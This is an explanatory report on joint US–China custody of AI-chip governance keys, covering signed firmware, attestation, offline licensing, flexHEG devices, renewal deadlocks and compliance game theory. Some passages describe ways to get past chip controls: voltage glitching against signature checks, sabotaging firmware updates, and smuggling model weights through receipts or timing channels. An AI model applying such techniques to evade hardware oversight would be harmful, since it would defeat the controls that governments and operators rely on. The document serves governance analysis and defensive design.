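# Could the United States and China Jointly Hold the Keys That Govern AI Chips?

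## What AI chip governance keys are and what holding them jointly would mean

AI chips, also called AI accelerators, are processors built for the calculations that train and run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Huawei's Ascend chips are the main American and Chinese examples. Each depends on firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip and controls its functions, and the chip runs that firmware only if it carries a valid digital signature. Whoever holds the secret key used to make the signature can change what the chip reports and allows, years after it leaves the factory. A governance key is a secret key of this kind used to apply public rules. It is used either to sign the rules, updates or licences that the chip will accept, or to show that the chip's reports are genuine.

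Companies hold these keys today. A few researchers have suggested that states should hold them jointly, so that an international agreement on AI would be hard to break. An agreement between the United States and China would matter most, but each has reason to fear that the other would use its share of the keys for sabotage or spying.

### Signatures and signed start-up

An iPhone update shows how a digital signature works. Before releasing the software, Apple reduces the file to a short fingerprint (a hash) and combines the hash with a secret number, the private key, to produce the signature. The phone computes the hash of the file it receives and uses a matching public key to test whether the signature belongs to that hash. If anyone has altered even one character of the file, the hash will be different and the test will fail. Apple can safely put the public key in every phone because it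 can be used to check signatures but not to make them. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites the iPhone as a familiar example of hardware that accepts only legitimate firmware and operating systems.

In RSA, the signature method that Nvidia's recent chips use, the signer publishes an exponent e and a number n that is the product of two large primes, and keeps a second exponent d secret. Leaving aside padding, the signature on a hash h is s = h^d mod n, and the chip accepts it if s^e mod n equals h. Anyone who could factor n could work out d and forge signatures, so the scheme's security depends on n being hard to factor.

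The Linux kernel document *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* describes how Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips, including the H100, start up. When the chip powers on, a small security processor inside it begins running code from memory that cannot be rewritten. The host computer then sends it a message containing a hash, a public key, a signature and the location of the next piece of firmware. If the signature is valid, the security processor starts that firmware, which then authenticates and launches the larger program that manages the chip. Engineers call this a chain of trust because each stage checks the next. The chain has to start from something fixed, and on the H100 it starts from keys that Nvidia fuses into the silicon during manufacture.

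This check is interesting for governance because it works against the chip's owner as much as against an outside hacker. An owner can replace ordinary software at will, but Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that a device with signed start-up runs only firmware the manufacturer has signed. Many devices add rollback protection, which blocks any version older than the one the chip has on record, so an owner cannot go back to an earlier and laxer set of rules. Physical attacks remain possible. The most common is to disturb the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check, so that a false signature passes.

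Chinese chips can work the same way. *Ascend-CC* (2024), a security design for Huawei's Ascend line, relies on the chip checking at start-up that its firmware is signed with the manufacturer's root key. Each manufacturer has its own root key, so a jointly held key for Nvidia's chips would not govern Huawei's.

### Three powers that are easy to confuse

Signing firmware, vouching for a chip's reports, and issuing operating licences are three powers that different bodies could hold separately, but people who talk about "controlling the chips" tend to treat them as one.

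Whoever can sign a chip's firmware can decide what code the chip runs. Makers usually arrange their signing keys in a hierarchy. *Automotive HSMs* (2026), a paper on security chips in vehicles, describes a typical one, in which a root key authorises intermediate keys and the intermediate keys sign the firmware. A thief who obtained signing authority could distribute malicious firmware widely, and every device would accept it as genuine. Two governments would achieve little by sharing an intermediate key if one of them still held the root key alone, because that government could authorise a new signing key in which its partner had no share.

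Vouching for a chip's reports relies on attestation, in which the chip signs a statement about its identity, firmware or past use that an outsider can check. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's confidential computing system, describes how this works on Nvidia's chips. Each chip carries its own identity key, fused into the hardware, and a certificate for that key that leads back to Nvidia's root certificate. The chip derives a second key from the fused secret and measurements of the firmware it has loaded, and uses that second key to sign its report. The report holds 64 records, mostly hashes of firmware and settings. The outsider first confirms with an Nvidia service that the certificates are still valid, then compares the records with reference values that Nvidia publishes. Nvidia therefore certifies the chip, can revoke the certificate, and sets the values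 that a healthy chip should report. Nvidia does not support attestation certificates from any other source for the external security chips that accompany its processors. A government with a share in this power alone could not stop a chip from computing, but it would have a say in whether outsiders believed the chip's report.

An operating licence is a signed, temporary permission without which a chip stops working or falls back to limited use. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) proposed tying a chip's functioning to a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator would renew periodically. Depending on the design, the licence runs out after a set amount of computation or a set amount of time. One scheme from the research institute RAND would let a chip with an expired licence keep running at 1% of its normal performance. The chip doesn't need an internet connection, because the licence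 is a small signed file that someone can deliver by hand, so researchers call this "offline licensing". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a separate mechanism from verifiable reporting, with its own attacks and open problems.

Nvidia, an American company under American law, holds the first two powers over its chips, and Washington already uses export controls to decide which of those chips may go to China. Huawei, which is under Chinese law, holds the same two powers over its Ascend chips. The third power barely exists yet. Some chip firms sell licences that switch particular features on or off, but in its August 2025 statement *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia denied that its GPUs contain kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely, and said that they should not.

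Petrie and Aarne think it may be possible to write new firmware for existing chips that would require occasional authorisation from the maker or a regulator. If they are right, firmware signing is the largest of the three powers, because whoever holds the firmware key can create the licensing power where none existed. A government invited to co-sign licences while the other side still signed firmware alone would have good reason to think it had received very little.

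### What joint custody would mean

Joint custody means that both governments hold signing power and neither can use the full authority alone. Cryptography can split a signing key between them, or a chip can require a separate signature from each.

Petrie and Aarne set out the version with separate signatures in a few lines of code. The chip stores a list of n authorised signers with their public keys, and the number of signers required, k. When an update arrives, the chip computes the update's hash, checks each attached signature against the list, ignores duplicates, and installs the update once it has counted k valid signers. Different kinds of update can have different thresholds, and an update can change the list of signers.

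With many signers, the number of signatures required to change a rule (k) can be set anywhere from one to all of them. With two signers, k can only be 1 or 2. If k = 1, either government can impose any rule it likes, which is shared access rather than joint custody. If k = 2, each government can block every change. Joint custody between two governments therefore gives each a veto, and no voting rule can soften it unless they admit a third signer.

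How much the veto matters depends on what happens when nobody signs. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe a basic configuration for a group of "approvers" (major states or blocs). Assemblers would load the approvers' public keys into each device, and all approvers would have to sign any change to the rules. Each update would expire, after three months in their example, and the device would then lock down or drop to a restrictive baseline unless its owner had installed a newer update.

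Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed on a cap for the size of training runs and both signed it in January. By April, every chip under the scheme would need a new approval signed by both governments, even if they had stopped talking to each other. To guard against such a deadlock, Aarne and Petrie proposed that a majority of approvers could extend the current rules when the full group could not agree on new ones. That works reasonably well for a group of five, but a majority of two is both, so either government could still block an extension. Requiring only one signature would remove this veto but create another problem, which Aarne and Petrie also describe. One party could publicly agree to stricter rules while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres.

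A scheme could avoid expiry altogether by sharing only a verification-only key, which supports attestation but cannot stop or slow a chip, instead of an enforcement-capable key, which can. With either kind of key, joint custody covers only signatures. It does not by itself let either government inspect the chip's design, the factory, or the assembly line where someone loads the public keys, and a hidden flaw at any of those points could make the second signature useless.

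### Where the idea came from

The proposal grew out of American export policy, and its first target was China. The US Department of Commerce restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. When it tightened the rules a year later, it also asked for ideas on hardware that could limit the training of large models and so qualify for an exemption. CNAS argued in January 2024 that on-chip mechanisms could enforce such controls more precisely than a blanket ban, which smugglers were already evading. In that design, a single party, either the chipmaker or a regulator, renews the licences. CNAS listed enforcing future international agreements as a later use.

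A month later, in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry and colleagues (2024) sketched a system in which several parties would hold digital "votes" and "vetoes" over large uses of computing power. The chips would enforce the outcome through cryptography that requires more than one signature. Sastry and colleagues compared this to permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. They also called the idea speculative, perhaps justified only in extreme scenarios, and warned that it could give every party with a veto enormous power.

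The fullest treatment came in April 2025, in three reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government research funder. They describe the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, a proposed tamper-resistant unit beside an AI chip that verifies or enforces agreed rules. The first report, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), allows for anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states to set those rules. David Dalrymple, a co-author, had originally imagined chips that would enforce a multilateral ruleset by themselves and never report to anyone. The group concluded that key parts of this were probably infeasible, technically and politically, at least for early versions, and gave equal attention to designs that only verify. It also sketched a route to international use in which chipmakers would first build the security features to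 satisfy American export controls, and governments would later open the design to foreign experts. A Chinese official could fairly object that this asks Beijing to trust a device first built to enforce limits on China's access to chips.

Since then, the idea has appeared mostly in passing. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, includes multiparty control in a proposed Secure Chips Agreement. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, designs thousands of small licence-checking blocks spread across a chip and notes that they could require consent from several independent entities. Perhaps the closest political proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from outside government that would set up a US–China Executive Council, ban the largest training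 runs, and have its members develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on chips. Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme (2026), in *Resourced Authority*, use the same mechanism, a signed compute licence, to let the people affected by an AI agent, rather than states, vote on whether it keeps running.

Few studies directly address joint control of AI chip keys. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed work from 2022 to 2026 and sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness. Multiparty cryptographic control of training runs received the lowest of four grades, "speculative". Ansari found no prototype and no settled answer to basic questions such as how to manage the keys or what a chip should do when one signatory fails to respond. For shared authority to disable chips, Ansari found concepts but no detailed design. Neither government is known to have officially proposed joint US–Chinese custody.

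### Four questions that decide the matter

With no negotiation to study, the evidence has to come from neighbouring cases, and it differs in kind from one question to the next.

Past work is relevant to whether each side can trust the hardware. Engineers have searched chips in the laboratory for hidden switches and backdoors, and arms control specialists have run trials in which one country had to rely on monitoring equipment supplied by a rival.

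Can each side safely accept the other's veto? The evidence is partly strategic reasoning about how the power to disable a rival's chips would affect a crisis, and partly the record of how Beijing has treated foreign-controlled technology and how Washington has treated Chinese influence over American technology.

Game-theoretic models give conditions under which neither side would gain by defecting, so an agreement would hold. Earlier US–Chinese promises on technology give some idea of how the two governments behave after signing.

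The number of chips the keys would govern depends on how many American chips China buys, how many chips it makes itself, and how many chips already installed have no shared key.

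## Keys that only verify and keys that can restrict

Most fears about joint custody concern the power to stop a rival's chips, so limiting the scheme to keys that can only verify looks like an obvious compromise. Whether that limit would hold depends mostly on who can update the firmware.

### How a chip proves what it has done

Suppose the two governments agree that nobody will train a model with more than 10^26 operations (single arithmetic steps), and agree to show each other that they are complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how chips with signed start-up could supply the evidence.

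When an operator loads a job onto a cluster of chips, it first declares whether the job is training or inference (running a finished model), and which parts of memory will hold the data and the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns). System software that the operator cannot replace then compares this declaration with the code and data that pass through the chips. Without this comparison, an operator could disguise a forbidden model as something harmless, such as the output of a weather simulation.

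The software also has to count operations, and a single running total can count some of them twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, a chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. If each chip kept a single total, the first would add its own 2,000 to the incoming 3,000 and report 5,000, when the true figure is 3,000. They propose that each chip keep a separate count for every chip that contributed and pass the list along with the data. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes these chips routinely exchange.

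Data from outside the cluster is harder to handle. An operator could stop a run just below the cap, take out the half-trained model, and bring it back as "training data" for a supposedly new run. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an auditor could vouch for outside data, or that the system could hold it back for months. With a three-month delay, reaching ten times the cap by restarting would take at least 30 months.

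The chip then signs a record of what data it processed and how, which Petrie and colleagues call a receipt. The system can combine receipts. If three chips contributed X, Y and Z operations to a model, it can add these up and issue one signed statement that the model took fewer than 10^26 operations, without revealing the exact figure or the training method to the other government.

Inspectors from the other government check the signature, the chip's certificate and the firmware version. They send a fresh random number with each request so the operator cannot answer with an old report. They also need to know that no receipts are missing. Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip could keep a permanent count of the receipts it has issued, and inspectors could compare the computing time in the receipts with the total the chips could have supplied.

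A data centre with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of its rated peak, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours. An operator with receipts for 95% of the chip-hours would leave about 11 million unexplained, too few to hide such a run. Over seven quarters, though, the unexplained hours would add up to enough, so inspectors would have to carry the total forward from one quarter to the next.

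Both governments would use the shared key to sign the certificates that identify genuine chips and the list of approved firmware that inspectors compare the reports against. A government that held the key alone could certify doctored chips and have them issue false receipts. Joint custody of a verification-only key therefore mainly protects against forgery.

If an operator refuses to supply a report, nothing happens to the chip. Aarne and Petrie stress that the user always knows what it is verifying and can decline. Baker and colleagues note that the other side could presume that a refusal hides a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make refusal itself a breach. The other side would then retaliate outside the chip, most likely by ceasing to comply. But refusal is ambiguous evidence, because a government that says some chips went missing in transit, or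 that the inspectors' questions touched on military secrets, may be telling the truth.

Some pieces of this already work. Nvidia sells attestation commercially, and Baker and colleagues point to an open-source tool that issues a limited kind of workload certificate. They also cite a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined ran confidential safety tests on existing hardware. Nobody has built the full scheme. The problem of recognising a model that an uncooperative operator has disguised is still unsolved, and Ansari judged that attestation needs more research and development before it is fit for governance. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, concluded that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of work, although physical inspection of data centres could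 often replace them.

### How a chip obeys a signed ruleset

An enforcement scheme uses the same measurements to restrict what the chip can do. The flexHEG design places a small guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. This processor holds a ruleset that the key holders have signed. During a training run, it counts the operations and blocks any step that would take the run past the cap, without involving an inspector.

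Chandra and colleagues describe a fast loop, in which the device meters every job against its current licence without contacting anyone, and a slow loop, in which people decide what the next licence will allow. They place the governing authority with whoever holds the licence-signing key, because the device will apply whatever the keyholder approves.

The device also needs some way to make operators accept new rules, because an operator who dislikes a rule will not install it. A "stop" message would not work because, as Petrie and colleagues point out, the owner controls what information reaches the device and could block the message. Permission that expires is more reliable, because an owner who blocks the renewal loses permission to use the device. The expiry date can be part of the firmware update or of a separate licence that also names the oldest firmware version the device may run.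 The device needs a trustworthy clock for this. If it counted processing cycles instead of days, an owner could leave chips idle and save up permitted use for later.

Enforcement requires more of the hardware than verification does. For verification, tampering only has to leave marks an inspector can find. Those marks will not stop a government that has decided to break the agreement openly, so an enforcement device has to disable the chip before an attacker can bypass the rules. The device must also be able to check whether the rules are being followed. It can count operations, but it cannot easily tell whether someone will use a model's answers to attack a power grid. In April 2026, Ansari classed both flexHEG devices and hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without a working prototype.

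### When renewal talks fail

Aarne and Petrie propose a configuration in which all approvers must sign each rule change and each update expires. They prefer unanimity to majority voting because a majority could write a ruleset that slowed the type of chip or model used mainly by a state it disliked. Updates might last as little as a month at first, while bugs are likely.

Extending the current rules can require both governments' signatures or only one. Suppose Washington and Beijing sign a ruleset with a cap of 10^26 operations and a lifetime of 90 days. On day 60, Washington, alarmed by a safety test, asks to lower the cap to 10^25. Beijing refuses because it suspects the real purpose is to freeze an American lead. The firmware expires on day 90 with no agreement.

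| | Both must renew | Either may renew | The keys only verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the chips do on day 91 | Every covered chip in both countries locks down or falls back to a restrictive baseline | Chips that have loaded either government's extension keep running; the rest lock down or fall back | Every chip keeps running |
| What becomes of the cap | Nobody can train large models on covered chips, at any cap | The old cap of 10^26 stays in force | The cap rests on each government's word, and chips can still produce evidence about compliance |
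| Who gains from the deadlock | The side that can better bear a stoppage | The side that prefers the old rules, here Beijing | The side readier to train above the cap |
| The likeliest abuse | Withholding a signature to extract concessions | Secretly extending old rules after agreeing to stricter ones | Withholding reports, or using undeclared chips |

When both countries must renew, the one that would lose less from a lapse has the stronger bargaining position. A country with many uncovered chips, or with little AI work under way, can more easily wait. Aarne and Petrie worry most about a government that has secretly learned to bypass the device on its own chips. It could then refuse to sign, and its rival's chips would stop while its own kept running. They think even the possibility of this could make such agreements unacceptable to key states, and it would matter still more in a military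 crisis.

Letting either side renew the ruleset alone prevents the stoppage but makes cheating possible. Suppose that on day 120 Beijing concedes and both governments sign the lower cap. One of them then signs another extension of the old ruleset and uses it in a few of its own data centres, where the chips cannot detect that a newer ruleset exists.

Aarne and Petrie offer three remedies, and two-party custody weakens each of them. Requiring more signatures for an extension restores the veto when there are only two signers. Attestation would help, because chips could report which version they run, and rollback protection would stop them from returning to the old one after an inspection. But a government could move chips to a secret site and claim they had been lost in transit. The most ambitious remedy is to lock each government's signing key inside a tamper-proof device that numbers everything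 it signs and will not sign two conflicting rulesets. Each side would have to trust the device that held the other's key, and Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. They add that although a government could show a signature to prove it had signed something, proving that it had not would probably require evidence from every device holding a copy of its key.

If the keys only verify, nothing changes for the chips on day 91. Washington can still ask for reports and Beijing can still supply them, but neither has a technical way to impose the cap it prefers. Aarne and Petrie lean towards thinking this kind of agreement would be more stable, based on a game-theoretic model.

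### A baseline to fall back on

The best way to ease a deadlock between the two parties is probably a baseline ruleset. This is a restrictive set of permissions that nobody can revoke, and a device reverts to it when its firmware expires. Petrie and colleagues describe two kinds of work it might allow. Small clusters with a slow connection to the outside world could run anything, on the grounds that a determined wrongdoer could find that much computing power elsewhere. Larger clusters could run specific jobs that the authorities had permanently approved, such as inference on a model that had passed its safety tests.

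In the example, Chinese and American hospitals could keep running an approved diagnostic model on day 91, but a laboratory halfway through training a new model would have to stop. The veto would then threaten AI research but leave most everyday use alone, so it would give a rival much less leverage. Aarne and Petrie think a sufficiently generous baseline might make a separate extension procedure unnecessary.

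The level of the baseline is hard to set, because raising it gives more protection against the other side's veto but leaves less for the agreement to govern. Permanent approval is also risky, because people may discover what a model can do only long after its release. Permanence reassures chip owners, but it also means that if somebody finds a security flaw in the baseline, the key holders cannot force a fix onto devices whose owners would rather keep the flaw. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early devices, and they doubt that a major state would accept being locked out of frontier research indefinitely, even with a baseline to fall back on.

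### What a harmful update could do

An expired signature does its damage on a known date. A malicious update would come without warning.

The crudest use of the keys would be to disable chips, for instance with firmware that will not start or that expires within hours. Some flexHEG designs also include fuses that would permanently destroy the AI chip if someone tampered with its enclosure. A saboteur might try to trigger these fuses remotely, so Petrie and colleagues would keep the trigger separate from the updatable processor, where no outside message could set it off.

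Degrading the chips would be harder to notice. An update could slow them slightly or introduce errors into a small share of their calculations. Training runs go wrong for many reasons other than tampering, and a laboratory whose new model performed a little worse than expected might spend months looking for a fault in its own methods.

An update could also leak data. A guarantee processor has to read the data that passes through the AI chip, which may include the weights of a model that cost billions of dollars to develop. Altered firmware could hide fragments of this data in messages the device is allowed to send, including the signed receipts, or in the timing of those messages.

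The CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024 gives some idea of how many machines a single supplier's trusted update can disable. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its software, after a bug in its own checking tool let the file through. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines crashed. That is at least four times the number of H100s, then the leading AI chip, that Nvidia was expected to ship in all of 2024; Baker and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.5 million to 2 million. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many of the machines that had loaded it could not restart normally, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

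AI chips would have some protection that those computers lacked. CrowdStrike sent its file out automatically, whereas data-centre operators can install firmware themselves and try it on a few chips first. An expiry date weakens this protection, because the operator has to finish testing before the old version expires. A saboteur could also write an update that worked normally until a chosen date.

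Joint signing should make sabotage harder, since the second government would have to approve the update too. How much harder depends on whether its engineers can read the source code, understand it, and confirm that the file they are signing was made from that code. Urgent repairs would strain this arrangement most. If criminals were already exploiting a flaw in the firmware, the second government would have to choose between signing a repair it had barely examined and leaving everyone's chips exposed. It could also quietly do harm by refusing to sign a good repair. A second signature would protect only modestly against honest mistakes, because a reviewer looking for sabotage may well miss an ordinary bug.

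### Whether a verification-only key stays that way

Aarne and Petrie argue that an agreement based only on verification would add nothing to a government's direct power to restrict computing. This seems right as a description of the attestation key by itself.

Attestation relies on firmware, so a chip that can only report when it leaves the factory might gain the ability to require a licence years later through an update. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie says the fastest way to deploy an off-switch is firmware that uses a chip's existing security hardware. Petrie and Aarne note that an update could also change how many signatures later updates need.

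In a scheme that shares only the attestation key, it therefore matters who signs the firmware. If Nvidia continues to sign alone, it can make that change whatever share Beijing has in the attestation key. If both governments must sign, neither can make the change without the other. But they are then sharing a key that can enforce restrictions, whatever it is called in the treaty, and each can block the other's security fixes. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be possible to revoke the manufacturer's signing key and pass its authority to an agreed verifier. That would settle Beijing's complaint about Nvidia, but the verifier would then have the same power.

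Petrie and colleagues concluded that it was probably not feasible, at least in early devices, to build the limit into the chip so that it rejected any update that added a kill switch. Someone would have to define "backdoor", "kill switch" and "phoning home" precisely enough for a machine to recognise them in unfamiliar code. The layer that applied these definitions could never be changed, so it would have to be correct from the start.

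Verification also carries a risk, because accurate reports can reveal secrets. A list of chip identities shows how many chips a country has and might show which ones arrived in violation of export controls. A hostile reader can use the firmware version to work out which known flaws may still be unpatched. Location checks infer distance from the time a chip takes to answer a signal. They usually locate a chip only to within a country, but they can be very precise if the other end of the connection is nearby.

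Designers can partly limit these leaks. A chip can delay its replies to blur its location, and inspectors can receive a pass or a fail instead of the underlying figures. These methods work when software can decide whether the rule has been kept. When it cannot, Petrie and colleagues propose a fallback that would probably alarm a military laboratory, in which a representative of the inspecting side reads the detailed records in a controlled room and leaves with only what they can remember.

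Even with these leaks contained, verification-only keys are safer only for as long as something prevents the firmware from changing.

### Keeping the power to restrict out of the chip

The most direct answer is to make the firmware permanent. The first stage of a chip's start-up code already is, so the basic technique is well proven. A complete verification system in permanent code exists only as an idea, and no one could update it once it was built. Its counting software would not recognise new ways of training models, and the chips could not switch to another signature method if mathematicians broke the original. Baker and colleagues calculate that if an unfixable flaw meant replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each, it would cost $120 billion.

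A less drastic option is to allow firmware updates but let the owner refuse any of them. Petrie and Aarne consider this sufficient for verification, because each report includes the firmware version that produced it, so the reader can decide how much to trust it. Petrie and colleagues reach a similar view, and see verification without forced updates as the most likely way to avoid chips that must phone home. Operators of many kinds of equipment have long been able to decide when to install new firmware, but nobody has tried this under a treaty.

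Owners who can refuse updates will accept those that give them more freedom and decline those that take it away, so a restriction hidden in an update would have to get past engineers with every reason to look for it. Those engineers would need the source code to check properly, but firmware for AI chips is generally proprietary. An owner who declines a genuine fix keeps a known weakness, and the other government may stop believing reports from the old version. Both put pressure on the owner to update, although the chip keeps running in the meantime.

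Two other proposals keep some enforcement but leave each government in charge of its own chips. In one, from Baker and colleagues, a country's chips need licences issued by a small group of that country's own chips. The rival watches all communication with the issuing chips, so it learns of every licence but cannot refuse any. The weak point is sabotage of the issuing chips, so Baker and colleagues would keep spares in highly secure storage.

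The other proposal, from Petrie and colleagues, is the binding commitment. Each government locks its own chips into an agreed ruleset for a fixed period, cannot undo the lock itself, and lets the other confirm it. If both promise to renew some weeks before the period ends, a missed renewal gives advance warning. In the earlier example, Washington would learn before day 90 that Beijing would not renew, and no chip would stop on day 91. This would give the two governments much of what they might want from a jointly held key without requiring either to accept the other's signature. Like the licensing scheme, the binding commitment exists only on paper, and it would still need a device that resists tampering by its owner.

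Separate monitoring devices go furthest, because they move the task off the chip entirely. A sensor that measures the current flowing into a chip does not need the chip's firmware key. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) reports such measurements from an Nvidia H200, and the accompanying recordings cover training, inference and non-AI work, including training episodes hidden inside declared inference. Measuring the current is much easier than drawing reliable conclusions from it when the operator is trying to deceive the sensor. As of April 2026, Ansari knew of no published study that gave a false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use.

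*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed design for the network connection. The device sits on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It computes a hash of everything that passes and sends only the hashes to the inspectors. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the operator must give the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it by rerunning the computation. If an operator had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of exposing it.

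The design is interesting for two rivals because neither has to trust a processor the other supplied. A passive optical splitter copies the light in the fibre, so the operator can see everything sent to the inspectors and confirm that it contains only hashes. When the device needs random numbers, each side commits to a value before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could hide information in the small variations allowed when a model is rerun. In the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 chips could smuggle out about 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. The design also assumes that inspectors can rule out every other route, including hidden radio links. So far the group has run a software simulation at about 39 megabits a second, far below the speed of a single data-centre link. It has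 called for a hardware demonstration, which it expects to be cheap.

Moving the monitor outside the chip still leaves some chance of sabotage. Baker and colleagues warn that sensors and network taps could contain hidden functions, and they recommend simple, identical devices that both sides can scan and take apart. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose rewrites and re-times each packet before passing it on. If it failed, the chips would keep computing, but the data centre could lose its connection to the outside world. A sensor on the power cable would avoid that risk but reveal much less about what the chips were doing.

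## Models of whether either side would keep to the agreement

A government that joins an agreement can still break it, so each side needs some reason to expect the other to comply. There are no past AI treaties to learn from, so researchers have built simplified models in which two states choose between complying and racing, and have worked out when complying serves a state better. These models are useful mainly for identifying what a state's decision to comply depends on.

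### The gamble in Aarne and Petrie's model

The model closest to joint custody is in an appendix to Aarne and Petrie's work on flexHEG devices. In this model, two states or blocs have joined an agreement, and each chooses whether to keep complying or cheat in secret, for example by training a forbidden model. Once one side detects that the other is cheating, it abandons the agreement too, and an unrestricted race begins. The race can end with either side winning safely, or with a catastrophe that ruins both, such as a great-power war or a loss of control over AI.

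Living under the agreement is worth 1 to each state. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Let W be the value of winning, d the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the first side to cheat wins if it does not. Cheating is then worth W × (1 − d) × q on average, and both states comply as long as

W(1 − d)q < 1.

Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to assume that W is at most 1.5 and d is at least 10%. At those values, cheating is worthwhile only for a state with more than a 74% chance of winning. Their main text describes the prize as worth "at least" 1.5 times the status quo, but this should be "at most", as in the appendix, because a larger prize makes cheating more attractive.

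The same condition can be rearranged to give the lowest risk of catastrophe that would keep both sides in the agreement, which is 1 − 1/(Wq). (The appendix also gives 1/W as the risk above which cheating never pays, however likely it is to succeed. Setting q to 1 gives 1 − 1/W instead.)

| Value of winning (status quo = 1) | First to cheat wins 50% of the time | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | No risk needed | 11% | 26% |
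| 2 | Any risk above zero | 33% | 44% |
| 3 | 33% | 56% | 63% |

The result is much less reassuring outside the middle of the top row. A state with a large stock of domestic chips outside the scheme might have a 90% chance of winning if it cheated first, and it would then prefer to comply only if it put the risk of catastrophe at 26% or more. If winning were worth 3 and the chance of winning were 75%, that threshold would be 56%.

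A value of 3 isn't extreme, since winning would be worth between 2 and 10 if states valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. If they cared mostly about keeping what they have, it would be worth little more than 1. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. The value depends heavily on whether the winner could dominate everyone else. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that this is not obvious, which would lower the value of winning. A forum essay, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, puts the chance of such dominance above 50% for a country that develops superintelligence alone.

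The 11% in the table also depends on giving both losing and catastrophe a value of 0, and it could be too low or too high. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a state would probably rather lose to a human rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing were worth 0.5 and catastrophe still 0, the figure would rise to 20%, because racing would be a safer bet. If losing stayed at 0 and catastrophe were worth −1, it would fall to 6%.

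A state that is ahead has less reason to join. With an 80% chance of winning, a prize of 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.08 to the leader, slightly more than the agreement. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the weaker side could close such a gap with concessions. Small concessions would be enough here, but with a prize of 3, racing would be worth 2.16, and it is hard to see what a rival could offer to match that.

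### Why verification may hold better than enforcement

Aarne and Petrie lean toward the view that an agreement would be firmer with chips that only report on compliance than with chips that enforce the rules, because enforcement would give each side a better chance of winning by cheating first.

When chips only report, the hardware doesn't stop the side that has kept its promises from turning its own chips to the same forbidden work as soon as it detects cheating, so the cheater's chance of winning stays close to 50%. Under an enforced ruleset, a cheater that had secretly learned to bypass its devices would have a longer lead, because its rival could start working on a bypass only after discovering the violation. Until the rival succeeded, the cheater's veto would keep the rival's chips under the old rules.

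Aarne and Petrie make an exception for a violation that could be decisive before anyone could respond, because blocking it would be worth more than reporting it quickly. If monitoring were close to real time, the cheater would have to finish within perhaps a few hours, and in 2025 they did not find that particularly plausible. If inspectors collected reports only once a quarter, the cheater could have up to three months.

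The argument therefore depends on fast, reliable detection, and the technical methods for that are not yet ready. Baker and colleagues thought whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could give some assurance sooner, though how much is unclear.

Verification-only agreements also leave both countries with many unrestricted chips, so a collapse could set off a very fast and dangerous race. In the model, this extra danger makes the agreement more stable because both sides have more to lose by cheating, but a collapse would also do more harm.

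### How long the betrayed side has to respond

Aarne and Petrie assume that a betrayed state will respond in time. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, asks how much time that state would have and whether it would want to respond. In Gan's example, a leader and a follower agree to pause AI development for three years, with the follower six months behind. Each can pay for monitoring, and each can secretly resume work.

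In one model, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, undetected cheating 3.2, an open race 1.0, and waiting while the other side advances 0.6. Cheating that is caught in time leads to an open race. If p is the chance of catching it in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p, which is less than the 2.5 from restraint when p is above about 32%. Monitoring can therefore deter cheating even if it would miss most of it, provided it has enough time to work.

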